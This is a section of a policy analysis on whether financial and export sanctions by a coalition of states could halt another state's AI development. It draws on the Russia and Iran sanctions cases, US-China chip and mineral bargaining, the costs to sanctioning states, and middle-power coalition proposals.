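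The largest Chinese banks have the most to lose from secondary sanctions, but they have some reason to doubt the threat because Washington is least likely to punish them. Sanctions on large Chinese banks would leave many American companies unable to pay Chinese factories, and prices in American shops could soar, according to the Deccan Herald. The newspaper quotes Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official, who says many companies have ignored the threat of secondary sanctions and asks whether Washington really wants to strain its relations with China or the UAE by carrying it out.

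### Russia's trade after December 2023

On 22 December 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14114, which let the Treasury sanction foreign banks that served Russia's military industry. The penalties went as far as full blocking (Orrick's *US Authorizes Sanctions on Foreign Financial Institutions That Support Russia Industrial Base* (2024)) and applied whether the bank had acted "knowingly or unknowingly" (Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024)). According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, the transaction needed no connection to the United States. A Chinese bank could therefore lose its dollar accounts over a yuan payment whose purpose it had misunderstood.

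The threat initially applied to dealings with about 1,200 listed Russian people and companies. Koning (2024), a writer on payment systems, pointed out that foreign banks could still serve other Russians, even those under different American sanctions. In June 2024 the Treasury extended the threat to dealings with everyone blocked under its main Russia sanctions order, including Russia's largest banks.

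Within weeks of the original order, at least two Chinese banks had begun to audit their Russian business and planned to drop listed clients regardless of the transaction's currency or location, according to Ukrinform's *Chinese banks tighten restrictions on Russia after Biden's sanctions order*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites Russian media reports that Chinese banks were rejecting payments if Russian names appeared in the paperwork. In June 2024 the Russian subsidiary of Bank of China stopped dealing with Russian banks under American sanctions (The Moscow Times, 2024). The subsidiary's $6.7 billion in assets were far below 1% of its parent's, so the parent had much more to lose than the Russian business was worth.

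Much of the trade moved to other routes. By April 2024, middlemen were handling up to half of Russia's payments to China, according to Reuters sources cited in AML Intelligence's *Half of Russia's payments to China made through middlemen, sources say* (2024). Chinese exporters also turned to small banks and underground channels. In Radio Free Europe's *China In Eurasia Briefing*, Tom Keatinge of the London think tank RUSI calls this a "burner bank strategy", because the trade runs through banks whose loss would do little wider damage.

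Turkey is less able to use this strategy if its banks depend more on Western currencies. Koning found that Turkish exports to Russia were still falling in June 2024, six months after the order. He had earlier called the evidence anecdotal, and a decline in total exports doesn't show how much of the decline came from controlled goods.

Research from the Bank of Finland indicates what evasion cost. The median price Russia paid for sanctioned Chinese goods rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Higher prices made some shrinking trade look like growth. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in dollars but fell by 13% in volume (Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*), so the average price doubled. Turkish prices for sanctioned goods rose by 25% to 55% relative to other exports. A Bank of Finland paper, *From sanctions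 to price surges*, describes such increases as strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access to the goods.

The prices are weak evidence of the bank order's effect, since they also reflect almost two years of export controls before it. Some of the increase may also come from a shift towards better models. The banks' behaviour in early 2024 is stronger evidence, because it changed so soon after the order and the banks had a clear reason to change it.

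A similar markup on AI chips would hurt a developer with a fixed budget. $10 billion buys about 270,000 H200s at $37,000 each, but would buy only about 145,000 if the price rose by 87%. A government that regarded AI as vital could probably find the extra money, though, and Chinese buyers have already paid triple the old price for H200 servers. Russia could also turn to China, which makes its own ball bearings and was willing to sell them. If China joined the coalition, a state shut out by the other chipmaking countries would have no comparable supplier.

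When banks can't be deterred, a coalition may do better to threaten the dealers' supplies, because a dealer in AI servers who uses a burner bank still needs servers to sell. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a modelling study also published by the Bank of Finland, finds that targeted export bans against third countries helped to reduce Russia's imports of critical technology.

### Iran and Operation Economic Outcast

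On 24 August 2026 the Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to isolate Iran's economy. It promised to give every country a deadline to shut down the Iranian business American officials had identified. It also named five sectors of Iran's economy, including technology, and could now sanction anyone operating in them, wherever they were. Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) describes this as mainly a warning, because the Treasury already had broad powers, but notes that officials no longer have to link a company in those sectors to another forbidden activity before sanctioning it.

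A coalition could target AI in the same way, by naming the developer state's AI industry as a sector and sanctioning foreigners who operated in it or supported it. It would not have to prove where any particular chip had gone. However, a vague definition of the AI industry could also scare off ordinary software companies.

The table lists the main financial targets up to late November, as described by National Law Review and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

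| Date in 2026 | Target | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | UAE branches of Egypt's Banque Misr | Section 311 proposal |
| 4 September | Golden Global Bank, Turkey, and two subsidiaries | Full blocking |
| 10 September | Finance companies in Lebanon and the UAE | Full blocking |
| 14 September | VTB Bank, Russia | Full blocking |
| 17 September | BitBank, an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange | Full blocking |
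| 1 October | A7, a payment network linked to Russia | Full blocking and a proposed ban on certain transfers |
| 15 October | International Development Bank, Iraq | Full blocking, with time to end existing business |
| 15 October | Banco Internacional de Comercio, Cuba | Full blocking |
| 23 November | Iranian exchange houses and front companies abroad | Full blocking |

On 5 October OFAC warned that it could sanction foreign banks at any time, without notice, if they continued to deal with sanctioned Iranian banks. This raises *p* in a bank's calculation, since the bank can no longer count on a private warning and a chance to stop.

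Washington seems to have chosen its targets carefully. Golden Global was only Turkey's 35th-largest bank, with assets of about $517 million, according to CNBC's *U.S. sanctions Turkish bank accused of enabling Iran*. VTB had been under American blocking sanctions since 2022 and had little dollar business left. Banque Misr is one of Egypt's largest banks, but FinCEN's proposal covers only its UAE branches.

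China is Iran's largest trading partner, and the Treasury seems to have spared its large banks. In April 2026 it identified banks in China, Hong Kong, Oman and the UAE that allegedly handled Iranian money, and an official called this a first step towards secondary sanctions (Arab Times' *US Treasury Flags Banks in Oman, UAE, Hong Kong and China* (2026)). The November round hit front companies in Hong Kong, but no mainland Chinese bank appears among the main targets. This fits the view that Washington's threats are least credible against the most important banks.

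FinCEN has identified about $14.7 billion of payments between January 2025 and August 2026 that may belong to Iran's shadow banking networks. The largest routes led to the UAE through banks in China ($2.6 billion), Singapore and the United Kingdom (a little under $1 billion each), according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities*. FinCEN had earlier found about $9 billion for 2024, all of it through correspondent accounts in the United States. Iran was therefore still using dollars in New York after decades of sanctions, which shows how much its traders need dollars and how often banks fail to recognise those traders.

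The monthly rate hardly changed, averaging $750 million a month in 2024 and $735 million a month over the following 20 months, even though OFAC had sanctioned about 1,000 Iran-related people, companies, ships and aircraft since February 2025, according to the US Treasury. This suggests that sanctioning one front company after another may not work well. But FinCEN counts only what banks notice and report, so better reporting could hide a real decline. Almost the whole period came before Operation Economic Outcast, so the figures can't show whether threatening the banks works better.

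The data on Banque Misr are also hard to interpret. Its UAE branches handled about $1.8 billion for 103 suspected front companies between January 2024 and June 2026, but only $520 million in the last 12 months of that period. The average monthly flow had fallen by about 40%, from $71 million to $43 million, before FinCEN proposed its rule. The bank may already have been dropping these customers, or the customers may have moved to a less conspicuous bank.

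Evidence from the autumn of 2026 won't settle the matter either. Klein (2026) reports in *'Iran's Leaders Are Panicking'* that an American naval blockade has stopped Iran's seaborne oil exports at the same time. Iran therefore has far less oil money to move, whatever its banks do.

### Ways to pay without a dollar bank

Regional banks are probably the most important way around these sanctions. Researchers at Renmin University in Beijing openly proposed using smaller Chinese banks for trade with Russia to avoid secondary sanctions (Jennings, in *China, Russia could bypass barriers to buoy business as Western sanctions bite*). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that large Chinese banks generally comply when the threat of sanctions is credible, while a separate network of banks and clearing systems continues to serve sanctioned countries. Bank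 of Kunlun, which handles Iranian business, is already under American sanctions, so further ones would do it little additional harm.

These banks can settle in yuan through China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), without an American bank. This makes a payment harder for Washington to see or freeze, but the Treasury can still close the dollar accounts of a large bank that uses CIPS as punishment, so yuan payments evade sanctions best when neither bank has any dollar business. Iran has also developed its own messaging system for dealings with foreign partners, which could replace SWIFT for some payments (Israel National News' *US targets Iran's financial, tech networks over sanctions evasion, repression*).

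*Netting* lets companies trade without sending money across the border. Suppose one Iranian company has earned $10 million in yuan by selling copper in Shenzhen, and another wants to buy $10 million of machines there. The copper company pays the machine maker from its Chinese account, and the buyer of the machines pays the copper company in rials in Iran. Israel National News' *Trump administration targets Iran's financial lifeline with new sanctions* describes an official Iranian exchange centre that matches exporters with importers and supports tens of billions of dollars of trade a year.

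Netting can cover a state's imports from a country only up to the value of its exports to that country. A state that sells a country $2 billion of goods and wants to buy $10 billion of servers from it can net at most $2 billion. Barter has the same limit, and each side must also want what the other offers. FREE Policy Briefs, a series by economists, describes barter-like deals in Russia's trade. China exports so much to Southeast Asia that it would rarely reach the limit, but a smaller developer state might reach it quickly.

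Cryptocurrency is useful to smugglers for smaller sums. The Treasury says that one broker of Iranian oil has processed more than $100 million in cryptocurrency since 2023, which would buy about 2,700 H200s at $37,000 each. That might be enough for a small AI project. But the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them, so a smuggler who holds a large sum in stablecoins also risks losing access to it.

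With all these methods, somebody must eventually pay the chipmaker. Nvidia and the large server makers sell in dollars and have no reason to accept yuan from an obscure bank or payment in copper. A dealer who receives yuan in Shenzhen has to obtain dollars before buying more servers, which usually requires a bank that Washington can threaten. Donovan (2025) similarly argued in testimony to Congress's China commission that the evasion systems of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea rely on procurement networks in third countries and have weaknesses that Washington could exploit.

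### Laws that forbid compliance

Other governments can forbid their companies to obey American sanctions. The EU's *blocking statute* does this for certain measures against Iran and Cuba. It failed its main test after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. European companies gave up their Iranian business because they couldn't risk losing access to dollars (Kyiv School of Economics, 2025). The EU then set up INSTEX, a separate payment channel for legitimate trade with Iran, which also failed.

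The conflict may return over Cuba. A US order issued in May 2026 threatens foreigners who do business there, and the United States has designated 55 people and entities under it (CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*).

A blocking statute makes compliance more expensive. If the large bank in the earlier example faced a 10% chance of a $50 million fine at home for dropping the dealers, dropping them would cost it $1 million in profit and an expected $5 million in fines. It would then comply with Washington only if *p* were above 6 / 500, or 1.2%, instead of 0.2%. A government would need much larger or more certain fines to keep its banks in the trade. A bank can also claim that it dropped a customer for ordinary commercial reasons, which would be hard to disprove.

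China has had similar rules since 2021. Its commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with foreign sanctions that it considers unjustified, and a Chinese company that loses business can sue those who comply. The government also controls the country's largest banks and could instruct them to keep a customer. But it seems to have let them give in to the American threats over Russia, presumably because it wanted them to keep their dollar business. It might well decide differently if the sanctions threatened its own AI industry.

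### A coalition without the United States

The euro, yen and sterling together account for roughly a third of international payments by value, compared with about half for the dollar. A coalition that controlled those three currencies could make the same kind of threat, and the EU has tried it on a small scale. In July 2025 it banned transactions with two small Chinese banks over their Russian business. China responded by barring two Lithuanian banks from dealing with Chinese ones.

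Such a coalition could threaten less of a bank's business. A bank with $100 million of business in euros, yen and sterling would give up $1 million of profit only if it saw more than a 1% chance of losing that business. Creating that much risk still seems achievable if Washington stays neutral. The threat would probably work well against a small developer state, because its foreign suppliers' banks would have little reason to defend the trade.

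The threat would be much weaker if the United States were the developer state, because Washington could threaten banks that obeyed the coalition. A bank with $500 million of dollar business and $100 million in the coalition's currencies would side with Washington unless the coalition's threat seemed at least five times as likely to be carried out. The EU could in theory order SWIFT to disconnect American banks, but few people would believe a threat to do so because it would disrupt so much of Europe's own trade.

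The coalition could stop direct sales without the help of foreign banks, however, because its members could order their own manufacturers and banks not to take part. They would need secondary sanctions only against dealers and banks outside the coalition that helped the goods reach the United States.

Besides adding its currency to a coalition, China could order the small banks it supervises, which American threats fail to deter, to stop handling payments for the banned trade. In *Hit It with Your Best Shot*, a CNAS study of 20 cases of American economic pressure, Kilcrease (2026) argues that any country able to undermine the pressure matters, whether ally or adversary. If the United States and China both took part, another country developing AI would have very few banks left to use.

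### Financial sanctions over AI

The US Treasury does not appear to have blocked any bank or company for buying AI chips or training a powerful model. Chip cases such as Megaspeed's have led to criminal investigations and additions to the Entity List, which restricts supplies but does not freeze money. The closest financial sanctions concern surveillance. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, over facial recognition software that could identify Uyghurs. It has also blocked FANAP, an Iranian software company that it accuses of supporting surveillance tools, including facial recognition used by the morality police.

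The US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), S. 5252 or the BLADE Act, would bring financial sanctions closer to AI development by targeting companies that copy American models. The bill defines a *model extraction attack* as taking a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model, for instance by using fake accounts or breaching the owner's terms. Officials could infer this purpose from the number and timing of queries, or from many accounts acting together.

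The Commerce Department would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies that do this and those that sell them access to accounts. BIS would have to add them to the Entity List within 210 days, along with any subsidiary that is at least half owned by them. The president would also have to freeze all their property that is in the United States or held by US persons, unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

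If the department identified a leading Chinese developer, banks in New York would freeze dollar payments to or from that company the next morning. The company could keep serving Chinese customers in yuan and would probably survive. Renting a data centre in Malaysia would become much harder, because the owner's bank would not want to accept the company's money.

The BLADE Act as introduced contains no separate penalty for foreign banks. It would punish anyone who causes a violation, so a foreign bank that sent a blocked developer's dollars through New York could be liable, but a yuan payment between two Chinese banks would not be covered. Congress could close this gap by adding a clause like the one in Executive Order 14114. A coalition that wanted to halt dangerous AI would also need a different trigger for sanctions, such as training above an agreed limit, because a company could develop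 a far more dangerous model by its own methods without violating the act.

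## What the sanctions cost the states that impose them

When a government forbids its companies to sell chips to a developer state, the companies lose the income. The developer state may also retaliate, and companies in countries that took no part may run short of supplies. The ban also gives the developer state a strong reason to build its own factories, so the next ban will be less effective. A coalition has to bear these consequences for as long as the sanctions last.

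### Lost sales

The best evidence on lost sales comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). It compares American suppliers of Chinese companies on American export-control lists with similar American companies whose Chinese customers were not listed.

In the 20 days after the US government put a customer on an export control list, the supplier's share price fell by an average of 2.5%, adjusted for movements in the wider market. The average loss in market value was $857 million for each of 156 suppliers, or about $130 billion in all. Suppliers' revenue later fell by 8.6% and their workforces by 6.6%, relative to similar companies. Their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level, and banks lent them less and charged them more. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find that mutual funds with more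 exposure to these suppliers performed worse, so some of the losses reached ordinary savers.

A ban can also cost suppliers sales that it does not forbid. The suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed ones. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers within three years, at home or in friendly countries.

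The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, so it covers all their expected future profits. If investors discount future profits at 8% a year, it equals about $10 billion of lost profit a year, or 0.03% of American output. That loss is very small for the American economy but large enough for the companies to give them good reason to lobby against the controls. The share-price data end in 2022, so they mostly miss the controls on AI chips. The revenue and employment estimates also leave out some listings that affected a supplier only slightly, which may make the average loss look a little larger than it was.

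Nvidia sold about $17 billion to China and Hong Kong in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. When Washington began to require a licence for the H20 chip that April, the company wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. It reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the quarter to 25 October 2026, a rate of just under $10 billion a year. That rate isn't strictly comparable with the $17 billion, which includes products that needed no licence. Beijing also caused much of the loss in 2026 by holding H200s at the border. Restrictions hurt Nvidia less than they would most companies, because other customers are waiting for nearly every chip it can make.

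ASML depends more on China, which provided about 36% of its sales in 2024, when Chinese factories were buying ahead of tighter rules. The company expected that share to fall to around 20% in 2026. A ban on selling immersion machines to China, as in the MATCH Act, would eliminate much of its remaining sales there.

These losses are modest compared with what Taiwan would lose by cutting off the United States. North American customers provided about three quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025, or roughly $90 billion, equal to about a tenth of Taiwan's output. Only part of this came from AI chips, so a ban on those chips alone would cost less. But TSMC could not expect other AI companies to buy the chips if the coalition had also stopped its own AI development.

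### Why a threat becomes weaker with use

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain economic leverage by the structure of global trade and financial networks. Many of these networks have a few hubs that nearly everyone uses, such as the dollar payment system. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call using hubs in these ways *weaponized interdependence*. ASML and TSMC are hubs of this kind in the chip supply chain.

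How much a state can demand by threatening to shut others out depends on how well they could manage without the hub. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, express this as a condition. A target gives in only if

*C ≤ V(trade) − V(cut off)*

where *C* is what it costs the target to comply, *V(trade)* is how well off it is with normal trade, and *V(cut off)* is how well off it is after the threat has been carried out and it has adapted as best it can. The right-hand side is the most the threatening state can demand. When that state threatens to withhold goods, the right-hand side equals

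*loss = β / (σ − 1) × ln[1 / (1 − Ω)]*

where Ω is the share of the target's spending that goes to the withheld goods, σ is again the elasticity of substitution, and β, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how output grows when the target uses more of all its inputs. The loss is in logarithms, so consumption falls by a fraction 1 − *e*<sup>−loss</sup>. With β at 0.8, an assumed value, the formula gives these results:

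| Share of spending on the withheld goods | Fall in consumption, σ = 1.5 | Fall in consumption, σ = 2 | Fall in consumption, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 15.5% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 67% | 43% | 13% |

Suppose a state spends 10% of its budget on goods from the coalition and can't easily replace them, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2. A ban would reduce its consumption by 8.1%. If the state spends a few years building its own factories, until the share falls to 5% and σ rises to 5, the same ban would reduce its consumption by only 1%. The coalition would have lost most of its leverage even though it still controlled all the same factories.

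The formula works only when σ is above one. At or below one, the model's economy cannot produce anything without the missing input. A car factory without magnets is in a similar position, but the model leaves out stockpiles. The model also describes a small country that has no effect on world prices, so it fits Iran much better than China or the United States.

A target can start building alternatives before any ban. In the model, companies move production home when they expect a threat, so keeping a threat in reserve also uses up some leverage, though more slowly than a ban. A promise of benefits has less of this effect, because a target that refuses is no worse off. This is a reason for a coalition to offer something along with the ban, such as civilian technology in return for inspections.

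A state's allies also prepare for its sanctions. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) describes a "fragmentation doom loop", in which one country's departure from a shared payment system makes the system less useful to the others and gives them more reason to leave. Russia built its own bank messaging system after the sanctions of 2014, and China has expanded its own system for yuan payments. Both are still poor substitutes for the dollar system, but each time the United States uses its financial power, it gives other countries a reason to improve them.

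Chinese companies have behaved much as the theory predicts. Crosignani and colleagues find that companies on the American lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers in other countries also earned more. Listed Chinese companies, for example, bought more machines from ASML for several years, until the Dutch government restricted sales. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, shares in Chinese AI developers fell, but shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. Investors evidently expected the rules to bring SMIC more customers.

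However, the number of suppliers is a poor measure of how good the new ones are. A company that replaces Nvidia with a Chinese chipmaker still has one supplier, but it may get far fewer chips, and much worse ones. Because China's output of AI chips is still far below Nvidia's, a chip ban is probably still mostly effective for now.

### The American and Chinese bargain

China can use the same kind of leverage against the United States. The two governments' bargaining over chips and minerals since 2025 is the best evidence of what happens when a state restricts trade with another that has its own chokepoints.

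In the spring of 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods, and at one stage rates were heading towards 150%, according to Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended*. China also began to license rare earths. After a calmer summer, Washington issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September, a few weeks before the two presidents were due to meet. *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing called the rule "extremely malicious". In October China announced much broader mineral controls, and President Trump then threatened an additional 100% tariff.

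Trump and Xi settled most of this at their meeting in South Korea. The table lists the main terms, which come from a White House fact sheet described in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on US chip companies* (Lowenkron, 2025) and from the Hindustan Times article *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*.

| The United States would | China would |
|---|---|
| Suspend the Affiliates Rule | Suspend the October 2025 mineral controls |
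| Drop the threatened 100% tariff | Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite |
| Halve a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl to 10% | Buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years |
| Pause some other tariffs for another year | End its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm |

Washington kept its main controls on AI chips. It permitted sales of the H200 about a month later, but it is unclear whether this was part of the bargain. The White House said the general licences would in effect remove China's earlier mineral controls, but a year later exporters still needed licences. American officials were also complaining that magnets arrived too slowly and in smaller amounts than they had expected.

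NDTV Profit describes the continuing arrangement as a tacit understanding in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China lets critical minerals flow to the United States. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments extended the truce by only two months. Short extensions help a government that wants to maintain its threats, because it can retaliate by letting a suspension expire, but companies can't plan a factory when the trade rules may change in two months.

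The Commerce Department strained the understanding on 16 November by issuing its rule on renting chips abroad, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. The department had resisted the new restrictions for some time, while the Treasury secretary, the secretary of state and the trade representative pushed for them, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

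So far Beijing has not acted on the warning. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, although it could easily have retaliated by letting the ban return. Shortly afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives possible reasons for this restraint. A researcher at the commerce ministry said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and would respond according to the damage to Chinese companies. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Trump had also just lobbied successfully for the return of Jensen Huang, who favours selling chips to China, as head of Nvidia.

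The bargain suggests that retaliation can stop a government from widening its controls but is less effective at making it lift existing ones. China's mineral controls led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule within about six weeks, but they didn't end the chip controls or, a year later, prevent new ones. This is a single case, though, and Beijing may still respond once it sees how strictly Washington enforces the rule. If Beijing cuts off minerals in January and Washington then withdraws the rule, retaliation will look much more effective than it does now.

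China would probably retaliate much harder against a coalition that tried to end its AI development, because that is far more than Washington has ever demanded. The damage would probably start in the coalition's car factories, as it did in 2025. If the coalition were prepared to go without the minerals used in chipmaking but not those used in cars, it could come under pressure to give up long before its chip ban had much effect.

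### Harm to countries outside the dispute

A trade dispute mostly between the United States and China hurt European manufacturers in 2025, because China's April licensing rules for rare-earth exports applied to every country. In June the European car-parts association CLEPA said that several production lines and plants had shut for lack of rare earths, and that China had granted only about a quarter of the licences CLEPA's members had requested.

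The autumn truce helped Europe because China suspended the October controls for everyone. But the White House said the general licences would benefit American users "and their suppliers around the world". A German company that made motors for German customers had no such promise. Europe depended on a bargain it had not negotiated, and the United States had little reason to make concessions for such a company.

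The next shortage was of simple car chips, such as diodes and transistors, which often cost a few cents each. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes these chips. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the American Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule threatened to restrict Nexperia too. On 30 September 2025, the day after Washington issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of important company decisions, saying it feared the loss of technology and production capacity. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of the chips the company makes in Europe.

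The Dutch and Chinese governments disrupted car production on several continents in their dispute over Nexperia, although the company's products have almost nothing to do with AI. Carmakers had few spare chips and could not quickly approve replacements. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned of possible interruptions. China let shipments resume after the meeting in South Korea, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the dispute between Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese plants continued into 2026.

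Some countries outside a dispute gain from it. American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and other suppliers replaced around two thirds of them, according to McKinsey figures in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief*. Laptops from Southeast Asia cost 20% more per unit than those the United States had bought from China. The extra sales give countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia a reason to stay out of a coalition and sell to both sides.

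Exporters in a coalition that imposes sanctions can permanently lose some customers, even if the coalition meant the sanctions to be temporary. Research on the trade war of 2018 and 2019, also described by Mint, found that American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier outside China. A company that has paid for that search and tested the new supplier's products may keep buying from it even after the old one becomes available again.

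### The size of the task

Governments have imposed large-scale sanctions mainly on economies much smaller than those of the two leading AI powers. The table gives approximate shares for 2024, based on data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization.

| State | Share of world output | Share of world goods exports | Share of world goods imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 8% | 14% |
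| China | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Russia | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Iran | Less than 0.5% | Less than 0.5% | Less than 0.5% |

China exports about eight times as much as Russia. Clayton and colleagues point out that a large economy is also harder to hurt because it buys so much of what it needs from its own companies, which makes Ω small in their formula. A coalition that breaks off trade with China or the United States would therefore lose more than it did with Russia and probably do less damage in proportion to the target's size.

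In 2022 Bachmann and colleagues estimated that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5% and 3% of its output. Germany lost most of its Russian gas within months and avoided a deep recession, which gives the estimate some support. In 2024 Baqaee and colleagues estimated that ending all trade with China would cost Germany about 5% of its output at first and about 1.5% in the long run.

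Under the earlier formula, a country that spends 5% of its budget on goods from the developer state loses 4% of its consumption when σ is 2 and 1% when σ is 5. The value of σ is lower at first because companies can replace few of their inputs in the first months, and it rises as they replace more over several years. A coalition would therefore lose the most at the beginning, when its members are also least sure that the sanctions will work.

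IMF economists estimated in 2023 that a severe split into trading blocs could cost up to 7% of global output, and that some countries could lose 8% to 12% if technology also stopped flowing between the blocs. These estimates are more reliable as rough sizes than as exact amounts, because the models assume a value for how easily one input can replace another (σ). They also poorly capture cases such as Nexperia, where the lack of an input worth a few cents stops a factory.

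Estimates for a complete break with the United States alone are harder to find, probably because few governments have considered one. Losses would vary greatly between countries. Canada's goods exports to the United States are worth nearly a fifth of its output, so it could hardly join such a break. Figures for trade in goods also understate how much Europe and Japan depend on the United States. In a later version of their paper on fragmentation, Clayton and colleagues estimate that American leverage relies on financial services, while China's relies on manufacturing. Washington could retaliate by restricting dollar payments, or by withholding cloud computing or parts for military aircraft.

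A coalition can ban a narrow set of goods and keep the rest of its trade. If its members stopped selling $50 billion a year of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China and changed nothing else, the lost sales would be about 0.1% of the combined output of the United States, the EU and Japan. A narrow ban is affordable in itself, but its total cost depends mostly on whether the developer state responds with a general trade war, which the coalition doesn't control.

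### Sharing the cost

A coalition could start by making itself less vulnerable to supply cut-offs. Clayton and colleagues find that a supplier's power rises steeply as its share of an input approaches 100%, so buyers can gain a lot of security by finding other sources for a few critical goods. With σ at 5, a buyer that spends its entire budget on one kind of input would lose about 60% of its consumption in a cut-off if a single state supplied 99% of that input, and 37% if the state supplied 90%. This is an extreme example, but it suggests that even a small magnet industry outside China could be worth an expensive subsidy.

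Joint stockpiles would help against a state that targets one member at a time, as China did when it restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026. Suppose ten members each use 100 tonnes of a mineral a year and want a year's protection. If each builds its own stockpile, they need 1,000 tonnes in total. If they share one and expect the developer state to cut off at most two members at once, 200 tonnes are enough. Against a ban on all ten, however, those 200 tonnes would last less than two and a half months. The coalition must therefore decide which kind of retaliation to prepare for, although rare earths are cheap enough to store that it could prepare for a ban on all its members.

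Buying the stocks takes time, and the developer state would see it happening and could buy more chips before the ban. A coalition worried about an AI project that might succeed within two years would lose too much time by waiting a year to fill warehouses. It would do better to stockpile now, while no ban is pending, and governments have other good reasons to do so.

Stockpiles don't help companies that lose customers. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a ban on exporting AI chips to the United States cost Taiwan $24 billion a year in profits and wages that it could not earn elsewhere. That would be about 3% of Taiwan's output, enough to make its government hesitate, but less than 0.1% of the combined output of the EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea and Taiwan. These states could pay into a fund in proportion to their output to compensate the companies and workers who lose most. The fund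 should cover lost profits and wages rather than lost sales, because a company that makes fewer chips also buys fewer materials.

Such a fund would have to exist before the ban begins, because the other members have less reason to pay once Taiwan has stopped its shipments. Taiwan would know this when deciding whether to join. The members could deposit the first year's money in advance, which would convince Taiwan more than a promise would.

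Members also need to impose the ban on the same day. When only the United States restricted chip-making technology, Chinese companies turned to ASML, so American companies lost sales while China still got advanced machines. If all the countries that supply a machine stop selling it together, their companies don't lose customers to one another and can no longer complain that they do.

The sanctioning states could also respond jointly to retaliation. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) that threats are more powerful when a breach in one relationship brings punishment in many. A coalition could use this defensively by agreeing that if the developer state cuts off minerals to Japan, every member will restrict its trade with that state. The EU has had a law for joint responses to economic pressure on a member state since 2023. A wider version would increase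 the developer state's losses from singling out one country, but it would also draw every member into each dispute. Members with little at stake might refuse to act, which would give the developer state less reason to believe the next threat.

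## Whether sanctions would make a state stop

Sanctions can fail even if the coalition shares their costs well, because the sanctioned government may accept its own losses and continue developing AI. Cutting off chips would then only delay the project, probably by a few years. To stop it, sanctions have to make the government believe that continuing is worse than giving up. How hard that is depends on the government, and the main proposals differ on this.

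### Who would sanction whom

One proposal relies on *middle powers*, countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil that have little chance of building superintelligence before the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that no coalition of them could match the superpowers' spending on AI. A coalition could still try to stop all countries from developing dangerous AI. Its members would accept checks that they were not developing it themselves, and would penalise any state that refused the same checks, including the superpowers.

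Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. They would also announce *red lines*, kinds of AI research that nobody may do outside the system of checks. As a state's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise in four steps:

1. stricter export controls
2. targeted sanctions
3. broad embargoes
4. full economic isolation

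All members would take each step together, so that the developer state knew what penalty each violation would bring and could not easily retaliate against one member at a time. Members would presumably restrict rare earths and industrial goods when they imposed the embargoes. It would make sense to use targeted sanctions from the start, because they could cut smugglers off from their banks and export controls are hard to enforce without them.

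The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world output and 20% of world population. Its designers consider this enough to put pressure on a superpower, yet achievable without a superpower joining. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have well over 20% of world output but only about 9% of the world's people, so they would need India, or about five other large developing countries, to meet the population condition.

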